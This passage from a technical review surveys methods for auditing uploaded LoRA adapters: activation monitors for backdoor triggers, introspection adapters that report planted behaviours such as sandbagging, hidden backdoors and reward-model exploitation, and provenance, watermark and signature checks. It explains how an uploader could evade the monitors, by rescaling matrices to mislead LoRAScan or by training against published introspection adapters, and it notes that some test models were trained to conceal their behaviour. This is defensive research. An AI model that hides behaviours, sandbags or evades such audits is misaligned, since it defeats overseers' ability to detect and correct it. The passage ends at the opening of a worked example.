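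The monitor widens its range after each flag, so a second prompt with the same trigger may pass. The operator therefore has to investigate the first flagged prompt.

An adapter that modifies only the query and value matrices, like those in PEFTGuard's main tests, doesn't change the two matrices this method uses, so the operator would have to monitor other matrices.

On the five models with poisoned human feedback, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried a simpler monitor that measures only how much the activations differ in size between the base and fine-tuned models. It caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts, while monitoring the directions caught at least 98.7% on every model. Size was also a less reliable signal than direction for the public image adapters.

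### Checking the input side of the adapter

Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, monitor the input side of the update. LoRA first multiplies the incoming numbers by the matrix A, which reduces them to as few values as the rank, and then multiplies the result by B. If A has learned to respond to a trigger, these values should jump at the tokens that contain it. For each modified matrix m, LoRAScan finds the largest magnitude M over all tokens in the prompt and the average magnitude ā, and computes the score

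s = M log(1 + M/ā)

The score is high only when the magnitudes are both large and concentrated on a few tokens. If a ten-token prompt has a magnitude of 1 at nine tokens and 10 at the last, the average is 1.9 and the score is 18.3. If the magnitude is 10 at every token, the score is 6.9.

Before deployment, the operator runs a small set of ordinary prompts and selects the 5% of modified matrices whose scores vary least. For each new prompt, LoRAScan calculates how many standard deviations the score at each selected matrix is above its usual value, averages these numbers, and rejects the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold. This requires one pass through the model before it starts to answer and doesn't require examples of backdoors.

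Obidov and colleagues tested LoRAScan on 75 backdoored adapters, covering five families of language models and three kinds of planted behaviour. It rejected 98.49% of the prompts that contained a trigger. The paper's abstract calls the error rate on clean prompts "small" but gives no figure. The adapters come from BackdoorLLM, a public benchmark that also supplied the LoRA models for *Watch the Weights*, so the two sets of results are not independent evidence that such monitoring works on other backdoors.

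A malicious uploader also appears able to influence which matrices LoRAScan selects. As explained in the first section, an uploader can divide A by 100 and multiply B by 100 without changing the model. The scores at that matrix then vary 100 times less, so LoRAScan would be more likely to select it. The uploader could therefore direct the monitoring to matrices where the trigger has little effect. Rewriting every update in a standard form first, with the QR and SVD steps described earlier, would prevent this.

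Both monitors are useful to whoever runs the model and sees the prompts, such as a company that builds a customer service tool on a downloaded adapter. A hub that only distributes files never sees those prompts, so it could recommend a monitor to its users but could not use one to clear an adapter before publication.

### From narrow test models to ordinary fine-tuning

Most of the language models in these experiments had a single planted peculiarity, which makes them easier to interpret than a model trained for general use. Minder and colleagues also applied their method to models with broad chat training and found minimal or no traces. Models trained on a specialised domain, but with more varied data than the main test models, showed weaker traces that were still partly detectable. Running an adapter may therefore reveal its topic if it was trained for one narrow task, but probably not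 if it was trained as a general-purpose assistant.

Results on image adapters seem to carry over better to adapters from other sources, possibly because users often make image adapters for a single subject or style. Gaussian probing was nearly perfect on the researchers' own SDXL adapters and still scored 0.924 on the public ones from Civitai, which other people had trained in many different ways.

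Zhong and Raghunathan provide some evidence that activations can also reveal broad language training. They ran a million conversations through the instruction-tuned versions of three open-weight language models, OLMo, Qwen and Llama. For each direction in the weight difference, they collected the conversations whose activations were most and least similar to it, and a language model summarised what these had in common. The summaries mentioned emojis for 26 of Qwen's directions but only one or two for each of the other models. In a separate test where emojis were appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

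This approach may find behaviour that averaging misses because it treats each direction separately. The average difference captures what fine-tuning adds to every text, while a single direction can represent behaviour that appears only in some conversations. The sample has to include those conversations, so a backdoor would remain hidden unless a sampled conversation happened to contain its trigger.

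The method also missed topics that were in the training data. OLMo's developers have published its fine-tuning data, and political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled from it, but none of the summaries for OLMo's directions mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the political data may not have changed the model's behaviour much. If so, a reviewer who runs a broadly trained adapter can learn something about what the training changed, but cannot conclude that a missing topic was absent from the training data.

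## Can the modified model be made to describe what changed?

The methods in the previous section give a reviewer clues to interpret, such as a list of words or an unusual activation. Asking the modified model what its adapter does would be simpler but rarely works, because fine-tuning can teach a model a behaviour without teaching it to describe that behaviour. Researchers have therefore trained a second adapter, called an introspection adapter, that makes a fine-tuned model report what it has learned. The reports can be very accurate for models that resemble the ones the introspection adapter was trained on. However, it also produces reports of behaviours the model never learned, and these read just like the true ones.

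### Training a model to describe its own fine-tuning

The auditor starts with a base model and trains many adapters for it, each with a different known behaviour. For each one, the auditor writes a short description y, such as "I downplay fire safety risks". The auditor then trains a single introspection adapter on all of these models together. At each step, the training program loads the base model with one of the behaviour adapters, adds the introspection adapter, and asks a question x, such as "What topic were you trained on?" It then adjusts the introspection adapter to make the correct description more likely. Everything else stays fixed. The quantity to minimise is

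L(S) = −average of log p(yᵢ | x; W + ΔWᵢ + S)

Here W stands for the base weights, ΔWᵢ for the updates of the i-th behaviour adapter, and S for the updates of the introspection adapter. The combined model assigns the correct description a probability p, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a description has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is −ln(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.92. The loss would be zero if both tokens had a probability of 1.

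To review an unknown adapter, the auditor loads it onto the same base model, adds S, and asks the model the question. S is the same in every review, so if the question is also the same, consistent differences between two reports must come from the adapters under review. However, S can lead the model to fill gaps in its report with behaviours that were common in S's training data.

### Hidden topics and news headlines

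In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) call their version of this method Diff Interpretation Tuning. They trained 4,760 rank-1 adapters that each make a model bring up one topic, such as the NBA, but only when the user's message starts with a particular code. They trained the introspection adapter on 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100. A separate language model rated, from 1 to 5, how similar each reported topic was to the true one.

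On Qwen3-4B, the average rating was 4.76 with the introspection adapter and 1.21 when the researchers asked the same question without it. They also asked each model 20 ordinary chat questions and had another language model guess the topic from the answers. These guesses scored 1.38. An AI agent that could question both the base and the fine-tuned model did even worse. When the researchers added the trigger to the 20 questions, the answers revealed the topic about as well as the introspection adapter did, which shows that the backdoors worked.

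The method also handled triggers that were not in its training data. When the trigger was a zero-width space (an invisible character), the rating was 4.66 with the character at the start of the message and 4.58 with it at a random position. The introspection adapter also worked well on higher-rank adapters. On fully fine-tuned models, it did well for Gemma3-4B and less well for Qwen3-4B.

These backdoors were easier to find than most of those in the earlier experiments. Examples with the trigger made up a third of each adapter's training data, compared with 1% to 5% in the tests of weight-only detectors. All the adapters also had the same kind of behaviour, so the introspection adapter only had to identify the topic.

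A second task shows how much this matters. Goel and colleagues trained 8,860 adapters, each on 100 news stories that expanded on one headline without quoting it, and trained another introspection adapter to report the headline. They then tested each introspection adapter on the task the other was trained for. The table shows the average ratings for Qwen3-4B.

| Training data of the introspection adapter | Rating on hidden topics | Rating on news headlines |
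|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| News headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No introspection adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each was almost useless outside its own task. The researchers attribute this to the small size and lack of variety of their training data.

Goel and colleagues also trained an introspection adapter to report a backdoor's three-digit trigger code instead of its topic. It found the code for none of the 100 test adapters on any of five base models. A reviewer may therefore learn what a backdoor does but not what triggers it. Knowing what it does is still useful because, as Goel and colleagues note, existing methods of searching for triggers mostly start from a known response.

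### Eight kinds of behaviour

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a larger base model, Llama-3.3-70B, and a much wider range of behaviours. They built 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories.

| Category | Models | Example of a behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbaggers | 28 | Answers mathematics questions correctly only when given a password |
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
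| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Obscured malign | 56 | Builds unhealthy dependence, alongside harmless distractions |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Heuristic following | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roleplay | 100 | Downplays fire safety risks |
| Benign roleplay | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert |

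The researchers added a second training stage to reduce invented reports. They held back a tenth of the models, had the introspection adapter describe them, and used another language model to score each report from 1 to 10 against the true behaviour. They then paired reports that scored at least 7 with reports that scored at least two points lower. Some pairs instead contrasted the true description with a description of an unrelated behaviour. They trained the adapter on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that makes the better report in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. This stage made the reports more accurate, both on held-out models from the training categories and on an outside benchmark.

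That benchmark, AuditBench, contains 56 models with 14 concerning behaviours, such as secretly promoting one country's interests. The models were also trained not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent investigates each model with a given tool and then makes ten guesses. The agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the introspection adapter and 53% with the next-best tool, a black-box one that needs only the model's outputs. With the best white-box tool, which uses the model's weights or activations, it succeeded in 44%.

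The six-point lead corresponds to three or four of the 56 models, and the models share only 14 behaviours, so the order of the tools could change on a different set. A run also counts as a success if any of its ten guesses is right, so a successful run can contain nine wrong guesses. The introspection adapter described the behaviour correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models, but the agent succeeded less often, so it probably missed some correct reports among the false ones.

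### Ciphers, reward models and sandbagging

Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models with a backdoor that makes them answer harmful requests encrypted with a cipher. The models otherwise behave normally. For each model, a program condensed many reports into five predictions, and in 57.8% of runs at least one prediction was right. The reports described a model that no longer refuses harmful requests, but never mentioned the cipher.

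One of the successful lists could still mislead a reviewer. Its first prediction was that the model downplays medical emergencies, which the researchers identify as a common hallucination of the introspection adapter. The second, that the model complies with requests uncritically, was correct. The fourth was that the model refuses harmful actions, though inconsistently. A reviewer who tested the second prediction with ordinary harmful requests would see refusals and might dismiss the only correct item on the list.

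Another test used a model that its makers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, the scoring system that guides a language model's training. The trained model had 52 related behaviours that the reward model was thought to favour. Across 100 questions, it reported 16 of these behaviours with the introspection adapter and two without it. One of the 16 was a behaviour its makers had not trained directly. However, no report stated the behaviours' shared aim of scoring well with the reward model.

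The evidence is weakest for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests. Shenoy and colleagues examined two sandbagging models from an exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute in which ten detection methods had failed. These models' responses included a claim of some form of sandbagging 33.0% of the time, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not sandbag. If one model in a hundred sandbags, a single such claim would raise the probability that a model sandbags from 1% to only about 2%.

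The details in the reports were also wrong. They typically described a model that answers questions on some subject incorrectly unless the user supplies a password, which is how the sandbaggers in the training set behave. The researchers tested only two sandbagging models, with no harmless models for comparison, and they acknowledge that the two may share some unrelated feature with the training set. The result is therefore better treated as a reason to run a larger test, although they present it in the main text as a detection signal where earlier methods found none.

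### What makes the reports better or worse

Larger base models give more accurate reports. On held-out models from the training categories, accuracy rose from 37.7% for Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with 14 billion. Without an introspection adapter, accuracy stayed below 10% at every size.

Training on a wider range of behaviours also helps, but mainly with behaviours similar to those in the training set. With the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model, increasing the number of training categories from one to seven raised accuracy on held-out models from 20.5% to 64.4%. Accuracy on AuditBench rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. These adapters went through only the first training stage, so the results probably understate what the full method can do at this size.

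The introspection adapter can be very small. One with rank 1 in a single layer kept 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter across all layers. In one example, words related to the planted behaviour already appeared in the middle layers of the fine-tuned model but faded before the output. With the introspection adapter, they persisted. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter mostly brings out information the model already has. This would explain why the model can correctly report a behaviour that the introspection adapter was not trained on.

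A report may also describe the base model instead of the uploaded adapter. To test this, Shenoy and colleagues trained an introspection adapter on top of each of two AuditBench models. The adapters reported the behaviour already in their base in 8% and 10% of responses. When the same behaviours were added after the introspection adapter was trained, the rates were 26% and 22%, not necessarily in the same order. A reviewer who wants to know what an uploaded adapter changed should therefore also run the introspection adapter on the base model alone, because claims that appear equally often there provide no evidence about the upload.

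### Unintended changes in public adapters

In all these experiments, someone had deliberately planted the behaviour that the model was meant to report. An adapter on a public hub may instead have a harmful side effect that its maker never noticed, such as weaker refusals after training on ordinary customer conversations. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether introspection adapters can report such changes.

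They downloaded 213 adapters from Hugging Face, 121 for Qwen3-14B and 92 for Gemma3-12B, and ran them on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories. A language model scored each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The change in safety for a category is the fine-tuned model's average score minus the base model's. A rise of at least 0.08 counts as "riskier", a fall of at least 0.08 as "safer", and anything between as "unchanged". In many categories, the average adapter made the model riskier, although the effect varied widely, while for copyright the average change was towards safety.

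The researchers trained a standard introspection adapter and a new design to report these changes. The standard design receives only the input x to each matrix, while the new one receives the outputs of the base weights and the uploaded adapter separately:

h = Wx + C[P(Wx), Q(ΔWx)]

Here P and Q normalise and compress the two outputs, and C combines the results. This is intended to let the introspection adapter identify which part of the computation comes from the upload.

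The table shows how often each method correctly answered "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier" for adapters that were not in its training data. "New" categories were also absent from the training data.

| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 64.6% | 48.4% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
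| Classifier that reads activations | 66.4% | 45.0% | 50.9% | 47.1% |
| Standard introspection adapter | 71.6% | 47.0% | 52.7% | 43.6% |
| New design | 72.6% | 56.3% | 60.6% | 51.9% |

In new categories, the standard introspection adapter was less accurate than always giving the same answer. The new design clearly beat that baseline on Qwen but led by only 0.9 points on Gemma. Accuracy favours a method that repeats the most common answer, so the researchers also used macro-F1, which gives the three answers equal weight. On macro-F1, the new design scored 43.5 against 21.7 for the constant answer on Qwen, and 26.3 against 22.5 on Gemma. The standard adapter scored higher than both on Gemma, at 36.7.

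All of these figures are uncertain because the test used only 12 Qwen and nine Gemma adapters. The training adapters were also less varied than their number suggests, since 17 of the 99 for Qwen came from one group's closely related training runs. Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. One new category, political persuasion, had only 20 requests, so a two-point rise in the score for a single answer would raise the average by 0.1, enough to change the label from "unchanged" to "riskier".

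Yoshida and colleagues concede that these results do not show a clear practical advantage over the classifier. When the classifier had already seen the uploaded adapters, it did better than both introspection adapters on new categories. They argue that the benefit is in the written reports. Models with an introspection adapter wrote reports that scored much higher than those from models without one, and the new design beat the standard one.

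The scores depend heavily on one language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which judged the harmful answers, wrote the reference reports and graded the new reports against them. The baseline models had also never learned to write such reports. A stricter test would be to grade each report against the references for a different adapter. If the score stayed high, the reports would mostly contain statements that fit any adapter.

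### Why a fluent report can be false

The published examples from this study show that a report's style reveals little about its accuracy. Two introspection adapters produced reports on how the same Qwen adapter handles cyberattack requests. Both reports were well organised and said that the model refuses most direct requests, with some exceptions. One said the exceptions did not amount to a broad shift, and the grader gave it 3 out of 5. The other described repeated failures on technically specific requests and got 5 out of 5. A reviewer without the reference reports would have had no reason to prefer either.

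Shenoy and colleagues report a high rate of false claims, especially when they apply the introspection adapter to the base model alone. The training set makes this likely because every model in it had a planted behaviour to describe, so the adapter never learned to answer that nothing had changed. On a public hub, where many adapters probably have no hidden behaviour, the introspection adapter would tend to give each of them a plausible description from its training categories.

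The auditor's choice of training examples also affects what the model reports. In one comparison, adding the benign roleplay models to the training set lowered the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that the many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report harmful behaviour. An auditor who trained only on harmful examples might get more false reports of harmful behaviour.

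The labels can be wrong. Shenoy and colleagues labelled each model with the behaviour they had tried to teach it, but some of the rare-quirk models never showed that behaviour in tests. Removing these models made little difference to the results. Yoshida and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring behaviour first, though this meant relying on a language model's judgement.

Reports counted as correct can also contain errors that would matter to a reviewer. In Shenoy and colleagues' study, the grading instructions for individual reports accept any description in the same category as the true behaviour. If a model withholds information from users who might harm animals, a report that the model constantly mentions animal welfare counts as correct, even though a reviewer relying on it would test for the mentions instead of the withholding.

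*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives another reason for caution, although it concerns models without introspection adapters. It re-examines experiments in which models seemed to report on their own activations. In one type of experiment, simple classifiers given only the input did about as well as the models, so the models' success did not require knowledge of their internal state. This objection is weaker for introspection adapters, because reviewers can ask every upload the same question, which then cannot reveal the answer.

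In their second, more relevant result, four open-weight models often claimed that someone had altered their activations when only the prompt was unusual. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models were detecting that something was odd, not what had caused it. The sandbagging reports might have a similar explanation, in which the introspection adapter responds to an unusual model and takes the details from its own training set, but nobody has tested this. By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) presents evidence that leading models do have special access to their own behaviour, though it also found that this ability does not easily carry over between models or tasks.

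### Using a report as a lead

A report is worth following up if it makes a specific claim that the reviewer can test and that appears more often for the uploaded adapter than for either the base model or harmless adapters on the same base. Repeating the question helps measure how often a claim appears but does not confirm it, because the introspection adapter can repeat the same false claim. Shenoy and colleagues also trained a version that answers yes-or-no questions about whether a model has a given behaviour, with over 90% accuracy. This version could help narrow a list of claims, but its answers would not be independent evidence because they also come from an introspection adapter.

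The reviewer has to confirm any reported behaviour with the introspection adapter removed, because that adapter can itself change how the model acts. If the model is reported to add errors when asked to fix spelling, the reviewer can give 100 misspelled texts to both the modified model and the base model, then count the errors in each one's output. A clear difference would confirm the behaviour, whatever produced the report. The reviewer cannot use this test where the output itself would be illegal.

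If the behaviour does not appear, the model's description may be false, or the behaviour may depend on a trigger. The reviewer could use the response the model claims to give to guide a search for the trigger, or check whether the activation differences described in the previous section point to the same topic. If neither produces supporting evidence, the claim remains unconfirmed and would not justify removing the adapter.

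The absence of a worrying report is even weaker evidence. The introspection adapter missed 36 of the 52 behaviours in the reward-model test. Shenoy and colleagues have published their introspection adapters, so an uploader could also run one on a malicious adapter before release and keep training until the model no longer reports the behaviour correctly. The AuditBench models were trained to resist ordinary questions, which is a weaker defence than training against the introspection adapter itself.

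Most of the work falls to whoever trains the introspection adapter, since applying it to another upload takes little effort. A platform would need to repeat the training for each base model it wants to cover, although it might not need all 682 example models. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter did as well on AuditBench when trained on 40% of them, about 270, as when trained on the full set. That effort could be worthwhile for a base model with tens of thousands of public adapters, but for a rarely used one, a reviewer would probably do better to test the uploaded adapter directly.

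## Can a reviewer establish which base model an adapter fits and who made it?

Every method that runs an uploaded adapter, including introspection adapters, needs the right base model, and the name in the file does not prove which one that is. A reviewer can use the weights to check part of the uploader's claim and, with reference adapters, can sometimes pick the right base model from a list of candidates. The weights are weaker evidence of which earlier adapter an upload derives from, and they do not identify who made it.

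A claim about an adapter's "origin" can mean any of four things, and the evidence for each is different.

| Question | Evidence in the file | How easily an uploader can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Which architecture does the adapter fit? | Shapes and labels of A and B | With difficulty, since the adapter would stop loading |
| On which exact base model did the maker train it? | Name in the configuration; directions of the updates | The name in seconds; the directions only by changing the updates |
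| From which data or earlier adapter does it derive? | Training record, if any; similarity to known adapters | The record in seconds; the similarity by further training or mixing |
| Who made it? | Name or digital signature, if any | The name in seconds; a signature is easy to remove but hard to forge |

### What uploaders state

Africa and colleagues collected the descriptions and file headers of 63,288 image adapters from a large hosting platform. They found the family of the base model for 98.1% of them, but they relied on the uploaders' descriptions, and a family can include several base models. Their SDXL group, for example, includes adapters for Pony and Illustrious, two fine-tuned versions of SDXL with their own weights.

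The amount of information in the files depended mainly on the training software. For 21% of the adapters, the software had written a detailed header with the optimiser, the learning rate, information about the images, and how often each caption and trigger word appeared. Another program, used for 45%, recorded only the base model, the length of training and a single trigger word. The remaining third were mixed.

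A detailed header can point to a hidden trigger. Of the 13,224 adapters with detailed headers, 22 combined a rare trigger word with regularisation (here, adding ordinary images so that the model behaves normally without the trigger). However, this count is weak evidence of how common hidden triggers are, because a maker who wants to hide one can delete or rewrite the header without changing the weights.

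Documentation is worse for models in general. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face lacked information about their origins. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, write that model-sharing platforms make this information optional and have no way to verify it. They note that a wrong entry may be an honest mistake, such as when someone re-uploads another person's model and fills in the form incorrectly.

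### What the matrix shapes rule out

The shapes of A and B are more reliable than the header because the adapter has to fit its base model. If a file contains updates for 768 by 768 matrices in 12 layers, it cannot fit a model with 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in 32 layers. The labels narrow the choice further, since different developers often name the parts of their models differently.

Several unrelated models can still fit. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen give the example of DINO, MAE and CLIP, three image models that share an architecture but were trained separately. Fine-tuning changes the numbers in a matrix but not its dimensions, so an adapter made for SDXL has the same shapes as one made for Pony. A shape check can therefore rule out a base model but cannot distinguish between two fine-tunes of the same one.

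### Comparing the directions of updates

The best evidence that a reviewer can go further comes from Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*. They trained 168 adapters for image classification on seven versions of CLIP with identical shapes, using eight tasks and three training runs for each combination. To compare two adapters, they write all the entries of each one's updates as a long list, P or Q, and compute the cosine similarity:

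cos(P, Q) = (P · Q) / (‖P‖ ‖Q‖)

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and the denominator removes the effect of the adapters' strengths. The result does not depend on how each file splits its updates into B and A, and a program can calculate it without multiplying B and A together.

| Base model | Task | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0.424 |
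| Same | Different | 0.0142 |
| Different | Same | 0.0002 |

The method identifies an adapter's base model by averaging the adapter's cosine similarity to the reference adapters for each candidate and picking the candidate with the highest average. It was right for all 168 adapters, even when the references came only from other tasks. In that harder test, comparing the sizes of the updates gave the right answer 26% of the time and comparing singular values 24%, while guessing would be right 14% of the time. The cosine scores also perfectly separated adapters whose base model was missing from the candidate list from those whose base model was on it, so a platform could set a threshold below which it gives no answer.

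An attention head compares a query with a key by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. For the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1), this gives 3 + 2 = 5. Swapping the coordinates of both, to (2, 1) and (1, 3), also gives 5. These coordinates can therefore be arranged in many ways without changing what the model does, and two separately trained models will probably end up with different arrangements. Their updates then point in unrelated directions, even for the same task.

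Kawamoto and colleagues show that if the arrangements are independent and random, the typical cosine similarity between adapters for two such models is at most about 0.0074. This bound holds for models with 12 layers and 12 heads of width 64 per layer, with updates spread evenly over the heads. Two training runs on the same model share an arrangement and start with the same gradient, so their adapters have positive similarity on average, at least in a simplified model of early training.

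The same explanation suggests that the method could fail on closely related models. A fine-tuned model inherits its arrangement from its base, so adapters for SDXL and its fine-tune Pony may point in similar directions. The perfect score does not show that the method can tell two fine-tunes of one base apart, because all seven CLIP models in the test came from separate training runs. The classifier described earlier also worked almost equally well on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which is another reason to expect difficulty with closely related models.

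A reviewer who can run the candidate base models can also test which ones the adapter works on. In the CLIP experiment, adapters raised the average accuracy of their own base model from 59.9% to 90.3%, but changed the accuracy of the other six by only about 0.2 percentage points. Closely related models are again harder to tell apart. *LoRA-X* (2025) describes adapters that users can transfer from one version of a model to another without retraining, and shows the transfer of a visual style from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a more compact model. An adapter that works well on one base model may therefore have been made for another.

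### Lineage tests need more than the adapter

Other researchers infer a model's ancestry from its complete weights. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen use the low rank of LoRA updates. If adapters of rank 8 and 16 are merged into separate copies of the same base, corresponding matrices in the two resulting models differ by a matrix of rank at most 24. The difference between unrelated models usually has full rank. To decide which of two related models came first, they measure how many weights are far from the average, since that number tends to fall during fine-tuning.

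They tested this on collections of 105 image models, with each collection descended from five unrelated base models. The method identified every parent correctly when the adapters had different ranks, 96% of parents when all had the same rank, and 94% for fully fine-tuned models. For a mixture of LoRA and full fine-tuning, the paper reports 83% in one place and 90% in another. For five published versions of Stable Diffusion, the method got all but one link right, placing version 1.4 below version 1.3 instead of beside it.

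However, this test would be circular if applied to an adapter file. The reviewer would have to add the adapter to a candidate base model to build the merged model, which would differ from that candidate by exactly the adapter's low-rank updates. Any candidate whose weight matrices have the right shapes would pass. *Origin Tracer* (2025), which looks for a low-rank difference between a base model and a suspected LoRA fine-tune, would have the same problem.

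Tests based on outputs face a similar difficulty, because a merged model that the reviewer has just built from a candidate will often resemble that candidate simply because it was built from it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test of whether two language models give more similar outputs than unrelated models do. On over 600 models, 90% to 95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real ones. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to several possible ancestors and returns a set that contains all the true ones with a chosen level of confidence.

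These methods become useful when the reviewer obtains the merged model from somewhere else, such as the company that runs it. If the reviewer also has the adapter, a simpler check is to subtract its updates from the merged model and compare the result with public base models.

### Recovering a private base model

With several merged models, a reviewer may be able to recover the base model without having any of the adapters. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, call their method Spectral DeTuning. It treats each merged matrix as

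W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ

where W is the same in every model and Mᵢ is a different low-rank update. The method takes the average of the merged matrices as its first guess for W. It subtracts this guess from each merged matrix and uses the SVD to keep only the strongest parts of the difference, which gives an estimate of each Mᵢ. Subtracting these estimates from the merged matrices and averaging again gives a better guess for W, and the program repeats the steps until the guess stops changing.

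Five merged models, made with adapters that other people had published on Civitai, were enough to recover Stable Diffusion 1.5. On a visual-difference scale where 0 means no difference, images from the recovered model scored 0.009 against the original's, and images from a fine-tuned model scored 0.514. The researchers used 8 or 12 merged models for the language model Mistral-7B, depending on the type of fine-tuning.

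The researchers presented this as a security risk because it can undo safety training, but it could also help a reviewer whose adapter belongs to a private base model. It requires the owner to have released several merged models built on that base. A collection of adapter files is not enough, because it contains the updates Mᵢ but not W.

The same study shows that complete weights can distinguish closely related models. The researchers added a descendant of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a group of models descended from version 1.5. The difference in weights between the added model and each of the others had full rank, while the differences among the version 1.5 descendants had low rank.

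### Detecting a reused adapter

A reviewer who knows the base model may still need to find out whether an upload derives from an earlier adapter, such as one a platform has banned. A disguised copy, with B and A rewritten as described in the first section, is easy to catch because its updates have a cosine similarity of 1 with the original's, but partial reuse is harder to detect.

Kawamoto and colleagues combined adapters from two, four or seven of the CLIP models, compressed each mixture to rank 16, and tested whether cosine similarity could show that a particular adapter was in it. The AUROC was 1.00 when the comparison mixtures lacked that adapter. It fell to 0.78 when they instead contained an adapter that the researchers had trained independently on the same base model and task. At a threshold meant to give a 5% false-positive rate, the method detected 52% of the reused adapters.

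Mixing probably causes some of this difficulty. If a mixture contains K equally strong adapters that point in unrelated directions, its similarity to each is 1/√K, which is 0.71 for two and 0.38 for seven. An independent retraining in a mixture of two would score about 0.424 × 0.71 = 0.30, close to the score of a reused adapter in a mixture of seven. A reviewer comparing two unmixed files should find it easier to tell reuse from retraining. The test still shows that two adapters can have high similarity without one being copied from the other.

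Similarity also does not say which adapter came first. Ogawa and colleagues address this for language models by measuring how probable each model finds the training text for a set of known tasks. They calculate

δ(f → m) = average of (S_m − S_f)

where S is the average log-probability that a model assigns to each token of the text. Suppose one adapter's maker trained it on medical text, and someone else continued training it on legal text. Going from the earlier model to the later one, δ should be positive for legal text and close to zero for medical text. In the other direction, it should be negative for legal text.

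With the original training examples, this method identified 74% of the parents in 25 family trees. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time in a tree of seven models. A reviewer could apply the method to adapters by running each one on the base model. They would also need to know all the training tasks and have every model in the tree, which is unlikely on a public hub.

### Watermarks, signatures and proofs

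A maker who cooperates can leave stronger evidence. *SEAL* (2025) watermarks the adapter's weights by having the maker insert a secret matrix between the adapter's matrices B and A during training. The maker can later show the secret matrix to a verifier to claim ownership. *LoRAGuard* (2025) instead trains the adapter to produce chosen responses to special inputs, so the owner can check for the watermark by querying a model that uses the adapter. This watermark has two parts, one that works when someone adds the adapter to a model and one for when someone subtracts it.

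For image generators, *AuthenLoRA* (2025) describes training a watermark together with the adapter's style, so that every image made with the adapter carries the watermark. With *LoRA-Key* (2026), a creator trains one watermark adapter and combines it with each style adapter before release. A private decoder then extracts the creator's message from a suspicious image.

All four methods require the maker to act before publication, and the reviewer usually needs the owner's secret or decoder to check the result. A reviewer therefore can't infer who made an adapter from the lack of a watermark. Finding a watermark shows that marked material went into the adapter, but someone else may have modified the adapter since. Because the watermark adapter in *LoRA-Key* is reusable, anyone who obtained it could also add it to harmful work and make that work appear to come from the creator.

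A digital signature links an adapter to a maker more directly. The maker signs the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has changed the file since. This shows that the holder of the key approved that exact file, not that they trained the adapter. Someone who copies the adapter can also rewrite B and A so that the original signature no longer matches but the adapter still works, then sign the new file with their own key.

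A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data used in it. *ZKLoRA* (Roy, Potash and Villagra, 2025) uses such proofs to let a customer try an adapter before its maker hands it over. The customer runs the base model and sends the maker the input x to each matrix the adapter modifies. The maker returns the adapter's output, BAx, with a proof that the calculation is correct.

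Checking a proof takes one to two seconds per modified matrix. For an adapter that modifies 80 matrices in a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the maker needed an average of 55 seconds of preparation and 47 seconds of proving per matrix, or about two and a quarter hours in total if run one after another. These figures are for a small test input of three sequences of five tokens each.

Roy and colleagues say that their protocol verifies an adapter's lineage and its compatibility with the base model, but the proof would accept any B and A with the right shapes, including matrices trained on another base model or filled with random numbers. The researchers also leave for future work a cryptographic commitment to the inputs that the base model supplies. A reviewer who already has the adapter file gains little from the protocol, because they can calculate BAx themselves.

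A separate project with almost the same name, *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), covers the training itself. It proves that each step of LoRA training followed the stated procedure, for models with up to 13 billion weights. If the proof also tied the starting weights to a public base model, it could show which base the maker used. But the trainer has to produce the proof, so a reviewer cannot create one from a finished adapter. The training data stays secret, and the proof does not identify who ran the training.

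### A worked case: an unsigned look-alike

Suppose a platform receives an unsigned adapter with SDXL listed as its base model. The adapter closely resembles one that another account published a year earlier, and the platform wants to know whether the same person made both.

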